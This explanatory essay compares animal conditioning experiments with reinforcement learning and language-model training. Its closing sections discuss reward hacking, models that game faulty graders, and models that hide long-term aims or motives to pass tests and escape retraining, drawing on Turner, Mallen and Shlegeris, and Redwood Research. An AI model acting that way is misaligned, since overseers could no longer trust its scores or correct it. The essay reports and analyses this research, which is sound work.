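Reward can also strengthen an action that did nothing to produce it. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where a hopper of grain appeared every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Six of the eight birds developed a distinct ritual. One turned anticlockwise around the cage, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

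Skinner thought that each bird did more of whatever it happened to be doing when the food came, which made it more likely to be doing the same thing the next time. One bird that had started hopping from side to side hopped more than 10,000 times after the food stopped. The hopping returned when Skinner restarted the food. After he extinguished it again, the food produced a walking routine instead, which is consistent with chance selecting the action.

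Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure with shorter intervals and recorded what the birds did in each second. Turning, wing-flapping and similar activities filled the time after a feeding and rarely came just before the next one, so accidental reward explains them poorly. In the last seconds before food, nearly every bird pecked at the wall around the hopper. This final action should have varied more between birds if chance had selected it. Birds that had to peck a key for food divided up the interval in much the same way as birds that got it free.

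Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that the pecking resembled a classically conditioned response to the approach of food. On this view, the situation brings out a behaviour before reward can select it. Staddon later wrote that Skinner had persuaded readers by appealing to their empathy with the pigeon.

Skinner's explanation does describe REINFORCE. Suppose that both actions earn a reward of 1 in the earlier example of an agent with two actions and no baseline. If the agent samples action A three times in a row, the probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.60, then 0.67, then 0.73. The chance that its first three choices are all the same is 40%, compared with 25% for an agent that isn't learning. The drifts towards A and B cancel out across many agents, but a single agent can choose one action more often for a long time even though both earn the same reward.

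A baseline stops the drift once the average reward has reached 1, although the agent keeps any preference it has already formed. If the free reward comes only some of the time, the reward is sometimes above the average and sometimes below it, so the preferences keep changing at random.

Skinner's account of superstition fits policy gradient algorithms better than it fits his pigeons. In these algorithms, useless actions share the credit for a successful episode, and averaging over many episodes doesn't always separate them from the useful ones. If an agent in a video game almost always spins around before pressing a button that gives a reward, few episodes contain the press without the spin. Training is then unlikely to remove the spin unless it wastes time or reduces the reward.

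### Schedules and the matching law

Most actions in nature aren't rewarded every time. A schedule of reinforcement is the set of rules that determines which responses produce a reinforcer. According to *Modeling VI and VDRL feedback functions* (2021), Skinner and his colleague Charles Ferster thought that timers, counters and relays could represent any schedule, which also makes schedules easy to program. On a variable-ratio schedule, food comes after a varying number of responses, as on a slot machine. On a variable-interval schedule, a timer makes food available after a varying time, and the next response collects it.

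In 1961 Richard Herrnstein reported what pigeons do when they can choose between two keys with separate variable-interval timers. Their behaviour followed what psychologists now call the matching law:

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of responses on each key, and R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of rewards from each. If a pigeon gets 40 rewards an hour from the left key and 20 from the right, it should make two-thirds of its pecks on the left. At 3,000 pecks an hour, that is 2,000 on the left and 1,000 on the right, so each key gives one reward per 50 pecks. Matching always equalizes the number of rewards per response.

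Researchers have since found matching in flies, mice, rats, monkeys and people, though subjects usually choose the better option slightly less often than exact matching predicts. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* gives a more general equation, which raises the ratio of rewards to a power, typically about 0.8 in animals. With a power of 0.8, the pigeon in the example would make about 64% of its pecks on the left key rather than 67%.

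Whether a learner that maximized reward would match depends on the schedule. On a variable-interval schedule, once the timer makes food available, it stays available until the animal collects it. The longer a pigeon ignores the less rewarding key, the more likely the next peck there is to produce food, so even a perfect maximizer would peck it occasionally. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands on Neural* describes matching as optimal or nearly so in such tasks. On a variable-ratio schedule, waiting doesn't improve the odds, so a maximizer would peck only at the better key. This trivially satisfies the matching law, because one key gets all the pecks and gives all the rewards.

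*Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal* (Guo and Hermundstad, 2025) extended the analysis to food sources that refill in different ways. For example, a worker may restock a shop shelf once it is empty, a pail fills whenever it rains, and a beehive recovers only if nobody disturbs it. When all the sources refill in the same way, visiting them at the best fixed rates produces matching in a wide range of environments. When the sources differ, matching can reduce the amount of food the animal gets.

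Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, constructed a task in which matching does badly. Option 1 gives a reward of 1 after option 2 and nothing after option 1. Option 2 gives a reward of 0.2 after option 1 and 0.4 after option 2. A learner that cannot remember its last choice can only pick option 1 with a fixed probability.

| Share of choices given to option 1 | Average pay of option 1 | Average pay of option 2 | Overall reward per choice |
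|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (best fixed mix) | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 75% (matching) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the best mix, option 1 yields more reward than option 2, so a learner that strengthens whatever yields above-average reward moves towards option 1. As it chooses option 1 more often, those choices follow option 2 less often, and the reward from option 1 falls. The learner settles at choosing option 1 75% of the time, where both options yield the same reward and it gets little more than half the reward it could.

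In simulations, an actor–critic and a simpler policy learner both ended up matching. Q-learning did not, because it estimates the value of each option and favours the higher one. With very little randomness in its choices, it eventually chose only option 2, which earns 0.4. Sakai and Fukai proved that a learner ends up matching if it tries to maximize reward but ignores how its past choices affect the options' current rewards. An agent that remembers its last choice can avoid this problem by alternating between the options, which earns 0.6.

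A related proof by Loewenstein and Seung covers rules that change connections between neurons according to the covariance of reward and neural activity. *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* applies this proof to fruit flies. REINFORCE with an average-reward baseline is a similar rule. It makes an action more likely when the action tends to coincide with above-average reward, and it stops changing behaviour when every action still in use yields the same average reward.

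This similarity between animals and policy gradient algorithms is real, but it doesn't show that animals use such an algorithm, because other rules also lead to matching. Matching may also simply be a strategy that needs few evaluations of the options. *Matching provides efficient decisions* reports that, in simulated variable-interval tasks, decision-makers that matched got 86.7% of the possible gain after evaluating the options once. Those that tried to maximize needed an average of 29 evaluations to do as well.

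### When the reward stops

Animals that got food for only some of their responses usually keep responding longer after the food stops than animals that got it every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect and have studied it since the 1940s.

A simple value learner does the opposite, and stops sooner if it was rewarded only some of the time. Suppose two agents learn to press a lever. After each press, they move their value for pressing one-fifth of the way towards the reward they received, and they stop pressing when the value falls below 0.1. When extinction starts, the agent that always got a reward of 1 has a value of 1, and the agent that got it half the time has a value of about 0.5. Each unrewarded press then reduces the value by a fifth, so the half-rewarded agent stops after 8 presses and the other after 11.

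Without a baseline, a policy gradient agent makes no update after a reward of 0, so it never stops pressing when the rewards end. If the baseline is the average past reward, the first unrewarded press counts as −1 for an agent that was rewarded for every press, but only −0.5 for one that was rewarded for half its presses. If both were pressing equally often, the half-rewarded agent's pressing weakens more slowly at first, as it does in animals.

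Many explanations of the effect in animals start from how hard it is to notice that the food has stopped. After constant reward, a single missing pellet signals a change. After reward on half the presses, five misses in a row happen by chance about 3% of the time, so an animal needs more presses to be sure. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* cites an agent by Redish and colleagues that showed the effect and used the time since the last reward to tell situations apart. Under partial reward, such an agent learns that pressing can still bring a reward after several misses, which an agent that is always rewarded never experiences. The learner in *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* reproduces the effect in a similar way, by updating its estimate of which of several hidden situations it is in.

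Another explanation is that an animal gives up after missing a certain number of expected rewards. If that number is 10, the animal makes 10 more presses when every press used to bring a reward, and 20 when half of them did.

Lowe, Almér and colleagues (2017) point out in *Affective–associative two-process theory* that the effect has exceptions. It appears most reliably when separate groups get the two schedules. When the same subjects get both, some experiments find the reverse, which is what the simple value learner predicts. Lowe and colleagues modelled two experiments that had produced opposite results. In one, rats heard two sounds. After one sound, pressing the correct lever was always rewarded, and after the other, pressing a different lever was rewarded half the time. These rats showed the usual effect. In the other experiment, people saw two colours that signalled different chances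 of reward, but the same response was correct for both, and the effect reversed.

The model explains the difference by adding a learned expectation of no reward. During training, the rats come to associate this expectation with the half-rewarded lever. After the food stops, they expect nothing after either sound, so they choose that lever both times. It is the correct lever for only one of the sounds, so the half-rewarded habit seems to last longer. This can't happen when both signals call for the same response. The simple value learner gets the usual effect wrong, and these models correct it by letting the learner use recent missed rewards as information about its situation.

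### How much experience it takes

An animal in a conditioning experiment also has to work out which of many sights and sounds matter. *Swift-Sarsa* (Javed and Sutton, 2025) turns this problem into a test for machines called the operant conditioning benchmark. In its largest version, the agent receives 60,000 signals, each either on or off, and only two matter. About once every 60 steps, one of these two comes on, and one of the agent's four actions then brings a reward four to six steps later. The other signals switch on and off at random, with about 3,000 on at any moment.

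The algorithm learns from temporal-difference errors and adjusts a separate learning rate for each signal, somewhat as attentional theories of blocking suppose animals do. Over 300,000 steps, in which a relevant signal appeared about 5,000 times, it came close to the best possible average reward across a wide range of settings. It did worse with 60,000 signals than with 30,000. The experiment shows that an algorithm can find a rare useful signal among thousands of coincidences, but there are no animal results on the same task for comparison.

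Animals often learn from far less experience than algorithms do. Thorndike's cat had mastered the simplest puzzle box by its 24th trial, while PPO failed to learn the simulated button task in two million steps. *Hippocampus-Inspired Cognitive Architecture (HICA) for Operant Conditioning* (2022) uses this kind of difference to argue that current reinforcement learning resembles evolution more than operant conditioning. These numbers exaggerate the gap, because a step in the simulation is one small movement and a cat makes many movements in a single trial. The cat could also already see, walk and claw, whereas PPO had to learn how to interpret the image and move around the arena.

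## What do animals bring to training that reward did not put there?

Animal trainers were among the first to report that the abilities and habits an animal brings to training affect what it can learn. Psychologists always knew that animals had such abilities and habits, but until the 1960s many assumed that these had little effect on learning. They thought a trainer could use any reward to teach any action the animal was capable of, in response to any signal it could perceive, so rats and pigeons could stand in for all other animals.

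### Raccoons, pigs and coins

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner, trained animals for zoos, shop displays and television commercials. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) reports that they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. Skinner's methods usually worked, but some of the failures looked alike.

For one display, the Brelands wanted a raccoon to put coins in a metal box. The raccoon quickly learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting go, and rubbed the coin against the inside of the box before dropping it. When they required two coins for each piece of food, the raccoon spent minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse over time, even though it earned nothing and delayed the food.

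Pigs trained to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank had a similar problem. At first they ran back and forth eagerly. Over weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coin on the way, push it along the ground with its snout and toss it in the air. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and didn't earn enough food in a day. Making the pigs hungrier did not help.

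Breland and Breland recognized these movements as instinctive feeding behavior. Raccoons rub and wash their food, which can strip the shell from a crayfish, and pigs dig for food with their snouts. The Brelands used the term "instinctive drift" for the way a trained action gradually gives way to an instinctive one that resembles it, even when the animal gets less food as a result. They blamed three assumptions from their own training as psychologists: that animals start training as blank slates, that differences between species don't matter, and that an animal can learn any response to any signal about equally well.

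These were trainers' observations, not controlled experiments. The Brelands conceded that Skinner's account of superstition might explain one case, a chicken that scratched at the floor while waiting for food. A stricter test of the third assumption soon followed.

### Taste and illness

John Garcia was studying the effects of radiation when he noticed that rats drank less in the radiation chamber than in their home cages. The chamber had plastic bottles and the cages had glass ones, so he suspected that the rats had connected the taste of plastic with feeling ill. In 1966 Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at every lick. They made some rats ill with radiation or lithium and gave others an electric shock to the feet. Then they tested the sweet taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet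 water much more than the bright, noisy water, and the shocked rats did the reverse.

Both groups had experienced the same taste, light and noise, so the result can't be explained by taste being easier to notice or illness being a stronger punishment alone. Several journals still rejected the paper, as Garcia (1981) recalled. He and his colleagues then found the same pattern with food pellets, which rats learned to avoid by size after shock and by taste after illness.

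Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out that the original experiment had no control groups. Illness might temporarily make rats wary of any unfamiliar taste, even if they haven't learned that a particular taste caused it. Miller and Domjan showed that such effects exist but fade within hours. In 1981 they gave rats a single pairing of either a taste or a light with either illness or shock. A day later, each rat received the other punishment without a cue, so that all of them had experienced both. Four days after that, rats that had received the taste before illness or the light before shock avoided that cue almost completely. Rats with the other two pairings showed no sign of learning.

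This reversal is a problem for the Rescorla–Wagner rule. In its full form, the learning rate is one number for the cue multiplied by another for the outcome. If taste has a higher number than light, rats should learn faster about taste whether the outcome is illness or shock. To fit the data, the rule needs a separate learning rate for each combination of cue and outcome, and the theory doesn't explain where those rates come from. Evolution is a plausible explanation, since bad food usually has a taste and rarely a sound. Rats can also learn to avoid a taste when illness follows four to six hours later, a delay that Domjan says has not worked in other kinds of conditioning.

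### Pecking that cancels the food

Psychologists regarded a pigeon's peck at a key as a typical operant action, meaning one controlled by its consequences. In 1968 Brown and Jenkins lit a key and then delivered grain, whatever the pigeon did. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* reports that 68 of their 70 pigeons pecked the key within 160 trials, usually starting between trials 20 and 40.

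Accidental reward might have kept the pecking going, because food followed it. Williams and Williams therefore changed the rule in 1969 so that a peck turned off the light and cancelled the food. A pigeon that never pecked would get food on every trial. An agent trained with REINFORCE would soon stop pecking, because only trials without a peck bring reward. Most of the pigeons kept pecking and lost a lot of food, and only one collected more than 90% of what was available.

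The pigeons did respond to the consequences, but they could learn to peck elsewhere more easily than they could learn to stop pecking. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) describes a further experiment in which a second key lit up at the same time as the first, and pecking the second key had no effect on the food. The pigeons moved most of their pecks to that key. When the experimenters swapped the two keys without any signal, the pigeons soon switched too.

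*Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* (Schwartz and Williams, 1972) reports that rewarding very brief pecks differently did not change how often they occurred, although longer pecks did respond to reward. Schwartz and Williams proposed that the brief pecks belong to the pigeon's normal feeding pattern and that food triggers them directly.

The strength of the effect remains uncertain. When Sanabria and colleagues later ran a similar procedure in which the key stayed lit after a peck, their pigeons largely stopped pecking it.

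### Learning without reward

Animals also bring knowledge that they acquired earlier without any reward. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points, once a day. One group found food at the end every day and made fewer and fewer wrong turns. A second group never found food and improved only a little. A third group found food only from the eleventh day on. On the twelfth day, after a single rewarded run, these rats made about as few errors as those rewarded from the start.

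Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning the layout of the maze for ten days and began to use that knowledge once there was food to reach. Psychologists call this latent learning. Defenders of the law of effect could attribute the unfed rats' slight improvement to the small reward of leaving the maze, but that reward doesn't easily explain such a large drop in errors after one meal.

In a study published in 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then took the lever away. They repeatedly fed one group the pellets and then made the rats ill with lithium. Another group got the same pellets and illness, but at separate times. When the lever returned, the rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed it less. The lever produced nothing during this test, so the rats could not have learned by pressing it that it led to something unpleasant.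 They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever gave pellets and that the pellets were now bad. This procedure is called outcome devaluation.

If food only strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the press, as Thorndike thought, changing the food later would not affect pressing. Sometimes it doesn't, and according to López, Soto and Bura (2016), some evidence suggests that with enough training, pressing becomes a habit that continues after the food is devalued, though they also cite a contrary result.

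### Model-free and model-based learning

These results fit well with machine learning's distinction between model-free and model-based learners. A model-free learner stores how good each action has been, or how likely it should be to take that action, without storing what the action leads to. REINFORCE, Q-learning and the basic temporal-difference method are model-free. A model-based learner stores predictions about the world and uses them to work out how good an action is. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues connect this distinction to Tolman, who thought that goal-directed behaviour relies on an internal model of the environment.

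A model-based learner can calculate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, like this:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

P(s′ | s, a) is the learned probability that the action leads to state s′, and R(s′) is the reward expected there. The last term is the discounted value of the best action a′ available afterwards. The learner adds up the results for every state the action could lead to.

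Suppose a press gives a pellet 90% of the time, a pellet is worth 1, and nothing of value follows. The value of pressing is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If illness changes the worth of a pellet to −0.5, a learner that calculates the value this way immediately gets 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.45 and stops pressing. A model-free learner still has 0.9 stored. With a learning rate of 0.2, it would have to press the lever and receive a bad pellet five times before the stored value fell below zero. Adams and Dickinson's test included no pellets, so a model-free learner would have pressed equally often in both groups.

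The maze results are consistent with this too. On the eleventh day, a rat with a map of the maze needs to learn only where the food is. A basic temporal-difference learner passes value back one step per run, so the first of 14 choice points would gain value only on the 14th rewarded run. Some model-free methods credit every choice in a successful run at once, but they also credit the wrong turns.

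Rats don't behave exactly like a model-based program. In early experiments by Balleine and Dickinson, rats that became ill once after drinking sugar water kept pressing the lever for it unless they were first allowed to taste it again. Rescorla later found that rats responded less even without another taste. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) tested whether the difference depends on how close an action is to the food. Sixteen rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse, to get sugar water. The researchers made eight of them ill right after a session with sugar water and the other eight six hours later, a delay that had not put rats off the sugar in earlier experiments. In a test without sugar the next day, the two groups performed the first action about equally often,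 but the rats made ill immediately performed the second action less. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the first action but not the second. A program with a complete model would have lowered the value of both actions at once, because both lead to the same sugar. Balleine and colleagues think that a classically conditioned process controls the action nearest the food, while the earlier action depends on how rewarding the rat has found the food.

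A combination of processes could also explain why pigeons peck a lit key even when pecking cancels their food. Lesaint and colleagues built a model with two parts. A model-based part learns that pecking cancels the food. A model-free part gives a value to objects instead of actions, so the lit key becomes attractive because food tends to follow it. The model adds the two results, with a weight that differs between birds. Suppose the model-based part rates pecking 1 point below holding back, and the key's attraction adds 0.6 points to pecking. A bird that gives 80% of the weight to attraction gets 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.28 in favour of pecking. At 20%, the result is 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.68, and the bird holds back. Each time a bird holds back, food follows the light and the key becomes more attractive again, so the pecking returns.

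Lesaint and colleagues changed this weight and reproduced the behavior of both the persistent pigeons of 1969 and Sanabria's more successful ones. They tuned the model by hand to match the general shape of the results, so the fit shows that the explanation is possible but not that pigeons' brains work this way.

### What plays the part of instinct in a language model?

A language model has no feeding instincts, but before reinforcement learning begins, pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, has already given it a strong tendency to write some things rather than others. *Hippocampus-Inspired Cognitive Architecture (HICA) for Operant Conditioning* suggests a test for machines with two similar stages. Researchers would first train a simulated animal in ordinary skills such as finding food, then introduce a lever and a light and see whether it learned to use them in fewer than ten trials.

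Pretraining matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model tries. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each problem, and each attempt is scored against the group's average. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is only 0.8%. When all eight fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing.

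Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave two models of similar size the same reinforcement learning on a number puzzle. Alibaba's Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Meta's Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already checked its work and backed out of dead ends more often than Llama did. Training Llama on examples of these habits before the reinforcement learning let it catch up with Qwen, even when the examples ended in wrong answers. Much as with Garcia's rats, what the models could learn from reward depended on the tendencies they already had.

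Even a meaningless reward can bring out an existing tendency. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Before training, the model wrote computer code in about 65% of its solutions, and after training in over 90%. Writing code tended to make its solutions more accurate. The researchers attribute the increase in code to a limit on the size of updates, which favoured outputs that were already likely. Llama models gained little from random reward.

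Part of the gain may have come from memorization. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave the same Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards reliably helped.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

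Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. They compared models before and after training by counting how many problems each solved at least once in k attempts, a measure called pass@k. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with many. On one set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, both versions of a smaller model solved 19, the original alone solved another four, and the trained version alone solved none.

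Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. With 128 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the success rate to 90% on one problem and reduces it to zero on the other, average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%, but the model can now solve only one of them.

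Other researchers found that models gained new abilities when trained for longer or on different tasks. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps, on 136,000 problems that included logic puzzles and programming as well as mathematics. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it got. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, but pass@128 fell on some mathematics tasks, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

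Success after many attempts is also an imperfect test of ability, since a model can reach a correct number by luck. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this by inventing operations on strings of letters and giving them meaningless names. They taught a Llama model what each operation did, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correctly applying two in a row. Afterwards the model could apply three in a row about 30% of the time and four about 15% of the time, which it had almost never managed before. Neither rewarding it only for single operations nor training it to imitate its own correct answers on pairs produced this skill.

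These results are compatible if reinforcement learning can combine and extend skills but rarely creates them from nothing. Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested this in December 2025 with small models whose pretraining they controlled completely. When problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining, reinforcement learning increased the number a model could solve at least once in 128 attempts. It could also extend a skill to a different kind of story problem if about 1% of the pretraining text was of that kind, but not if almost none was. Most of this evidence comes from small models and short training runs, so it doesn't show how much the much longer training at AI companies can add.

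Like instinct, pretraining determines which actions a learner tries first and which ones reward can easily strengthen. But pretraining is learning from text that people wrote, whereas a pig's rooting evolved because it helped pigs survive. Policy gradient methods also have no built-in counterpart of instinctive drift. If rubbing the coins delays the reward and the method discounts late rewards, further training makes rubbing less likely. Trainers sometimes add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, which pulls behaviour back towards its starting point, but they choose how strong that pull is.

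### Is reinforcement learning behaviourism in code?

Behaviourists such as Skinner explained behaviour by an organism's past experiences and responses, and gave thoughts and feelings little or no role. Critics say reinforcement learning does the same. The dispute sharpened in 2021, when David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* that maximizing reward could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. They said this was not behaviourism, because a reinforcement learning agent can build and use an internal state, such as a memory of what it has seen.

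Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that behaviourists never denied internal states. Skinner regarded them as products of an organism's genes and history, and looked to that history for explanations. Glukhov also matches the terms of the two fields, much as Sutton and Barto do. In one example, a robot rewarded only for a clean kitchen could get rid of the utensils, the pets and the children. It can't safely learn by trial and error that this is wrong, so someone has to supply that knowledge in advance.

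Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) go further in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that reinforcement learning inherited behaviourism's neglect of internal structure, and that this helps explain why AI systems have trouble recombining familiar parts in new ways. As evidence, they cite models that could solve competition mathematics but failed when they had to chain two school-level problems together. The experiment with invented string operations is evidence against blaming reinforcement learning, because in that experiment reward taught the model to combine what it knew.

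Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, accepts that AI training resembles the gradual, error-driven learning that Thorndike and Skinner described, and he sees its success as evidence that such learning is more powerful than critics believed. But on his account, a system trained with a simple learning rule may still reason through a problem in a way that is nothing like conditioning.

The critics are right that the field defines its problem only in terms of states, actions and rewards, but this definition leaves open what happens inside the agent. Model-free methods with a simple table of values come close to the stimulus–response theories that Tolman attacked. Dreamer-v3, which learned the simulated button task in the last section, does not, because it trains its policy on predictions from a learned model of its environment. Skinner also allowed for more than reward. In a passage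 that Glukhov quotes, he wrote that the environment made its first great contribution to behaviour during the evolution of the species, before any individual began to learn.

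## Is a model given reward as a dog is given a biscuit?

Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, argues that the explanation of reinforcement learning one might give to one's parents is wrong. That explanation likens training a computer to teaching a dog to sit, where the owner says "sit" and gives the dog a biscuit when it obeys.

### One training step

When a language model is learning to write code, its input contains the task, the text it has written so far and the output of any tools it has used. After the attempt, a grader scores it, and the training software uses the score to adjust the model's weights, with an update such as REINFORCE. The next attempt starts from a new prompt that contains neither the score nor the earlier attempt, so the score affects the model only by changing its weights.

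Ringer describes the process as it would seem to a conscious model. The model would wake up with no memories in an environment, act, and fall unconscious. Then it would wake up again, still with no memories but with slightly different tendencies. It would never see a reward.

A dog tastes its biscuit, and it can remember the taste and expect another biscuit the next time it sits. Adams and Dickinson's rats used this kind of expectation when they pressed a lever less for pellets that had become linked to illness.

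A dog perceives a biscuit, and the biscuit also sets off signals that change connections in the dog's brain. The dog doesn't perceive those changes, just as a model doesn't perceive an update to its weights. But the model doesn't perceive its training score either, because the score is used only to change the weights.

A model's input doesn't normally include a score, but trainers can add one. A coding model that runs the tests before it finishes also gets the results as input. The results are then part of its situation, like the lit key in a pigeon's chamber, and the model can respond to them within the same attempt.

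### Breeding dogs instead of feeding them

Ringer suggests comparing training to selective breeding. A trainer asks 100 dogs to sit, breeds the ones that do and kills the rest. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, although none ever got a biscuit. On this view, reward selects a model's parameters but gives the model no incentive.

Ringer uses this idea to explain an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with a video game called CoinRun. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept going right. During training, going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward, so the reward didn't favour either one.

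The breeding comparison is also flawed, because a breeder waits for useful variation to appear by chance and doesn't need to know how a dog's genes affect sitting. A policy gradient method calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the probability of the actions the model took, then adjusts the weights of a single network. In the earlier example, all eight attempts at the problem came from the same weights. The six failures contributed to the update by making their own tokens less likely, whereas the dogs that wouldn't sit died out. A closer equivalent would be a surgeon who records a dog's brain while it sits, adjusts the connections to make sitting more likely, and erases the dog's memory of the session.

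In selective breeding, as in AI training but not in natural selection, people choose the traits they want and the conditions in which they test for them. A sheepdog herds sheep because breeders selected good herders, but it doesn't herd in order to have puppies. Similarly, reward could produce a model that writes good code without making reward the model's goal. The comparison is weaker for what the learner can know, because a dog's genes don't encode what its breeder wants, whereas a language model can represent its developers' intentions and how its grader works.

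### Reward without a desire for reward

Ringer was restating part of *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. Turner argues that a trained agent probably won't have reward as its main goal. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

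Suppose a person trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin, pressing a button to deliver reward whenever it succeeds. The reward strengthens the computations that produce the successful actions, which concern rubbish and bins. Once the robot works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but training has never strengthened that tendency, and knowing what the button does is not a reason to want it pressed. A robot whose goal is a clean floor might even avoid the button, since pressing it could train the robot to press buttons instead of cleaning.

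Turner argues that training selects for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for pursuing reward itself. If the goal is the only red object in every training level, for example, training also selects for approaching red objects. Turner offers this as an answer to the objection that training selects for high reward and so should produce agents that pursue it. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who use contraception.

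There are also mathematical proofs that certain algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. These proofs require the agent to try every action at least once, and Turner points out that an agent that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself. A person who has never tried cocaine hasn't had the habit of taking it reinforced, however rewarding the drug would be.

In September 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. The restriction matters because a model-based agent can be designed to target predicted reward, choosing actions by calculating how much reward each one will bring, as in the formula in the last section. If its model of the world includes the button and predicts a high reward from pressing it, the calculation favours pressing it even if the agent has never done so.

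People also plan ahead, and some pursue pleasure for its own sake. Turner guesses in a footnote that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza without the pleasure. But Turner expects such motives to be secondary in intelligent agents that learn from reward.

Language models complicate the argument even when trainers use policy gradients. Turner originally reasoned that reward could become an agent's primary goal only if the agent started seeking it early in training, when it would know nothing about reward. But a language model has read about reinforcement learning during pretraining. It may reason about reward in its first attempts at a task, and training will strengthen this reasoning if it leads to higher scores. Turner has since withdrawn that argument and now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still doesn't expect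 ordinary training to produce a reward optimizer.

In a preliminary study at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on text about itself can affect how it pursues reward. They trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude, Anthropic's model, tends to reward hack, meaning to get a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The documents contained no demonstrations of reward hacking, but training on them could make the behavior more or less common.

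### Which motives earn the most reward?

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris combine several of these ideas in their behavioural selection model. They treat a network as a collection of computations that influence its actions, and predict that training strengthens the ones that lead to rewarded actions. A "motive" in this model is a tendency to choose actions that lead to a certain result, whether or not the network feels anything.

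Suppose a grader runs 100 tests on a program, and five of the tests contain mistakes, so that only a wrong answer passes them. A model that writes what the user intended passes 95, while one that aims to satisfy the grader passes all 100. So does a model with a hidden long-term aim, if it works out that scoring well will protect that aim from further training, and so does a model with a set of narrow habits, such as making every visible test pass. The developers can't tell the last three models apart by their scores, and the model they wanted scores lower than all three.

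In the model, as in Turner's argument, a high reward doesn't reveal an agent's goal. The model also implies that mistakes in the grader work against the intended goal in particular.

Reward is only one influence on the motives a model develops. Pretraining makes some motives more likely from the start, and the model may never find the behaviour that would earn the most reward. A general motive such as pleasing the grader has an advantage on unfamiliar tasks, where the model has no ready-made habit, while habits have the advantage on familiar tasks because they take less reasoning. The order of events can matter too, since a model that gets a low score for a clumsy trick early in training may never try the subtler version that would have worked.

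Developers also test models before releasing them, and may retrain or discard one that cheats. The breeding comparison works better at this stage, because people are choosing between whole models. But a model could pass such tests by hiding its motives as well as by having the intended ones. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that researchers concentrate too much on models that want reward, and that several similar motives are at least about as plausible. For example, a model might aim to keep its influence after release, and therefore pass up a reward that would expose it.

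### Reward hacking and reasoning about graders

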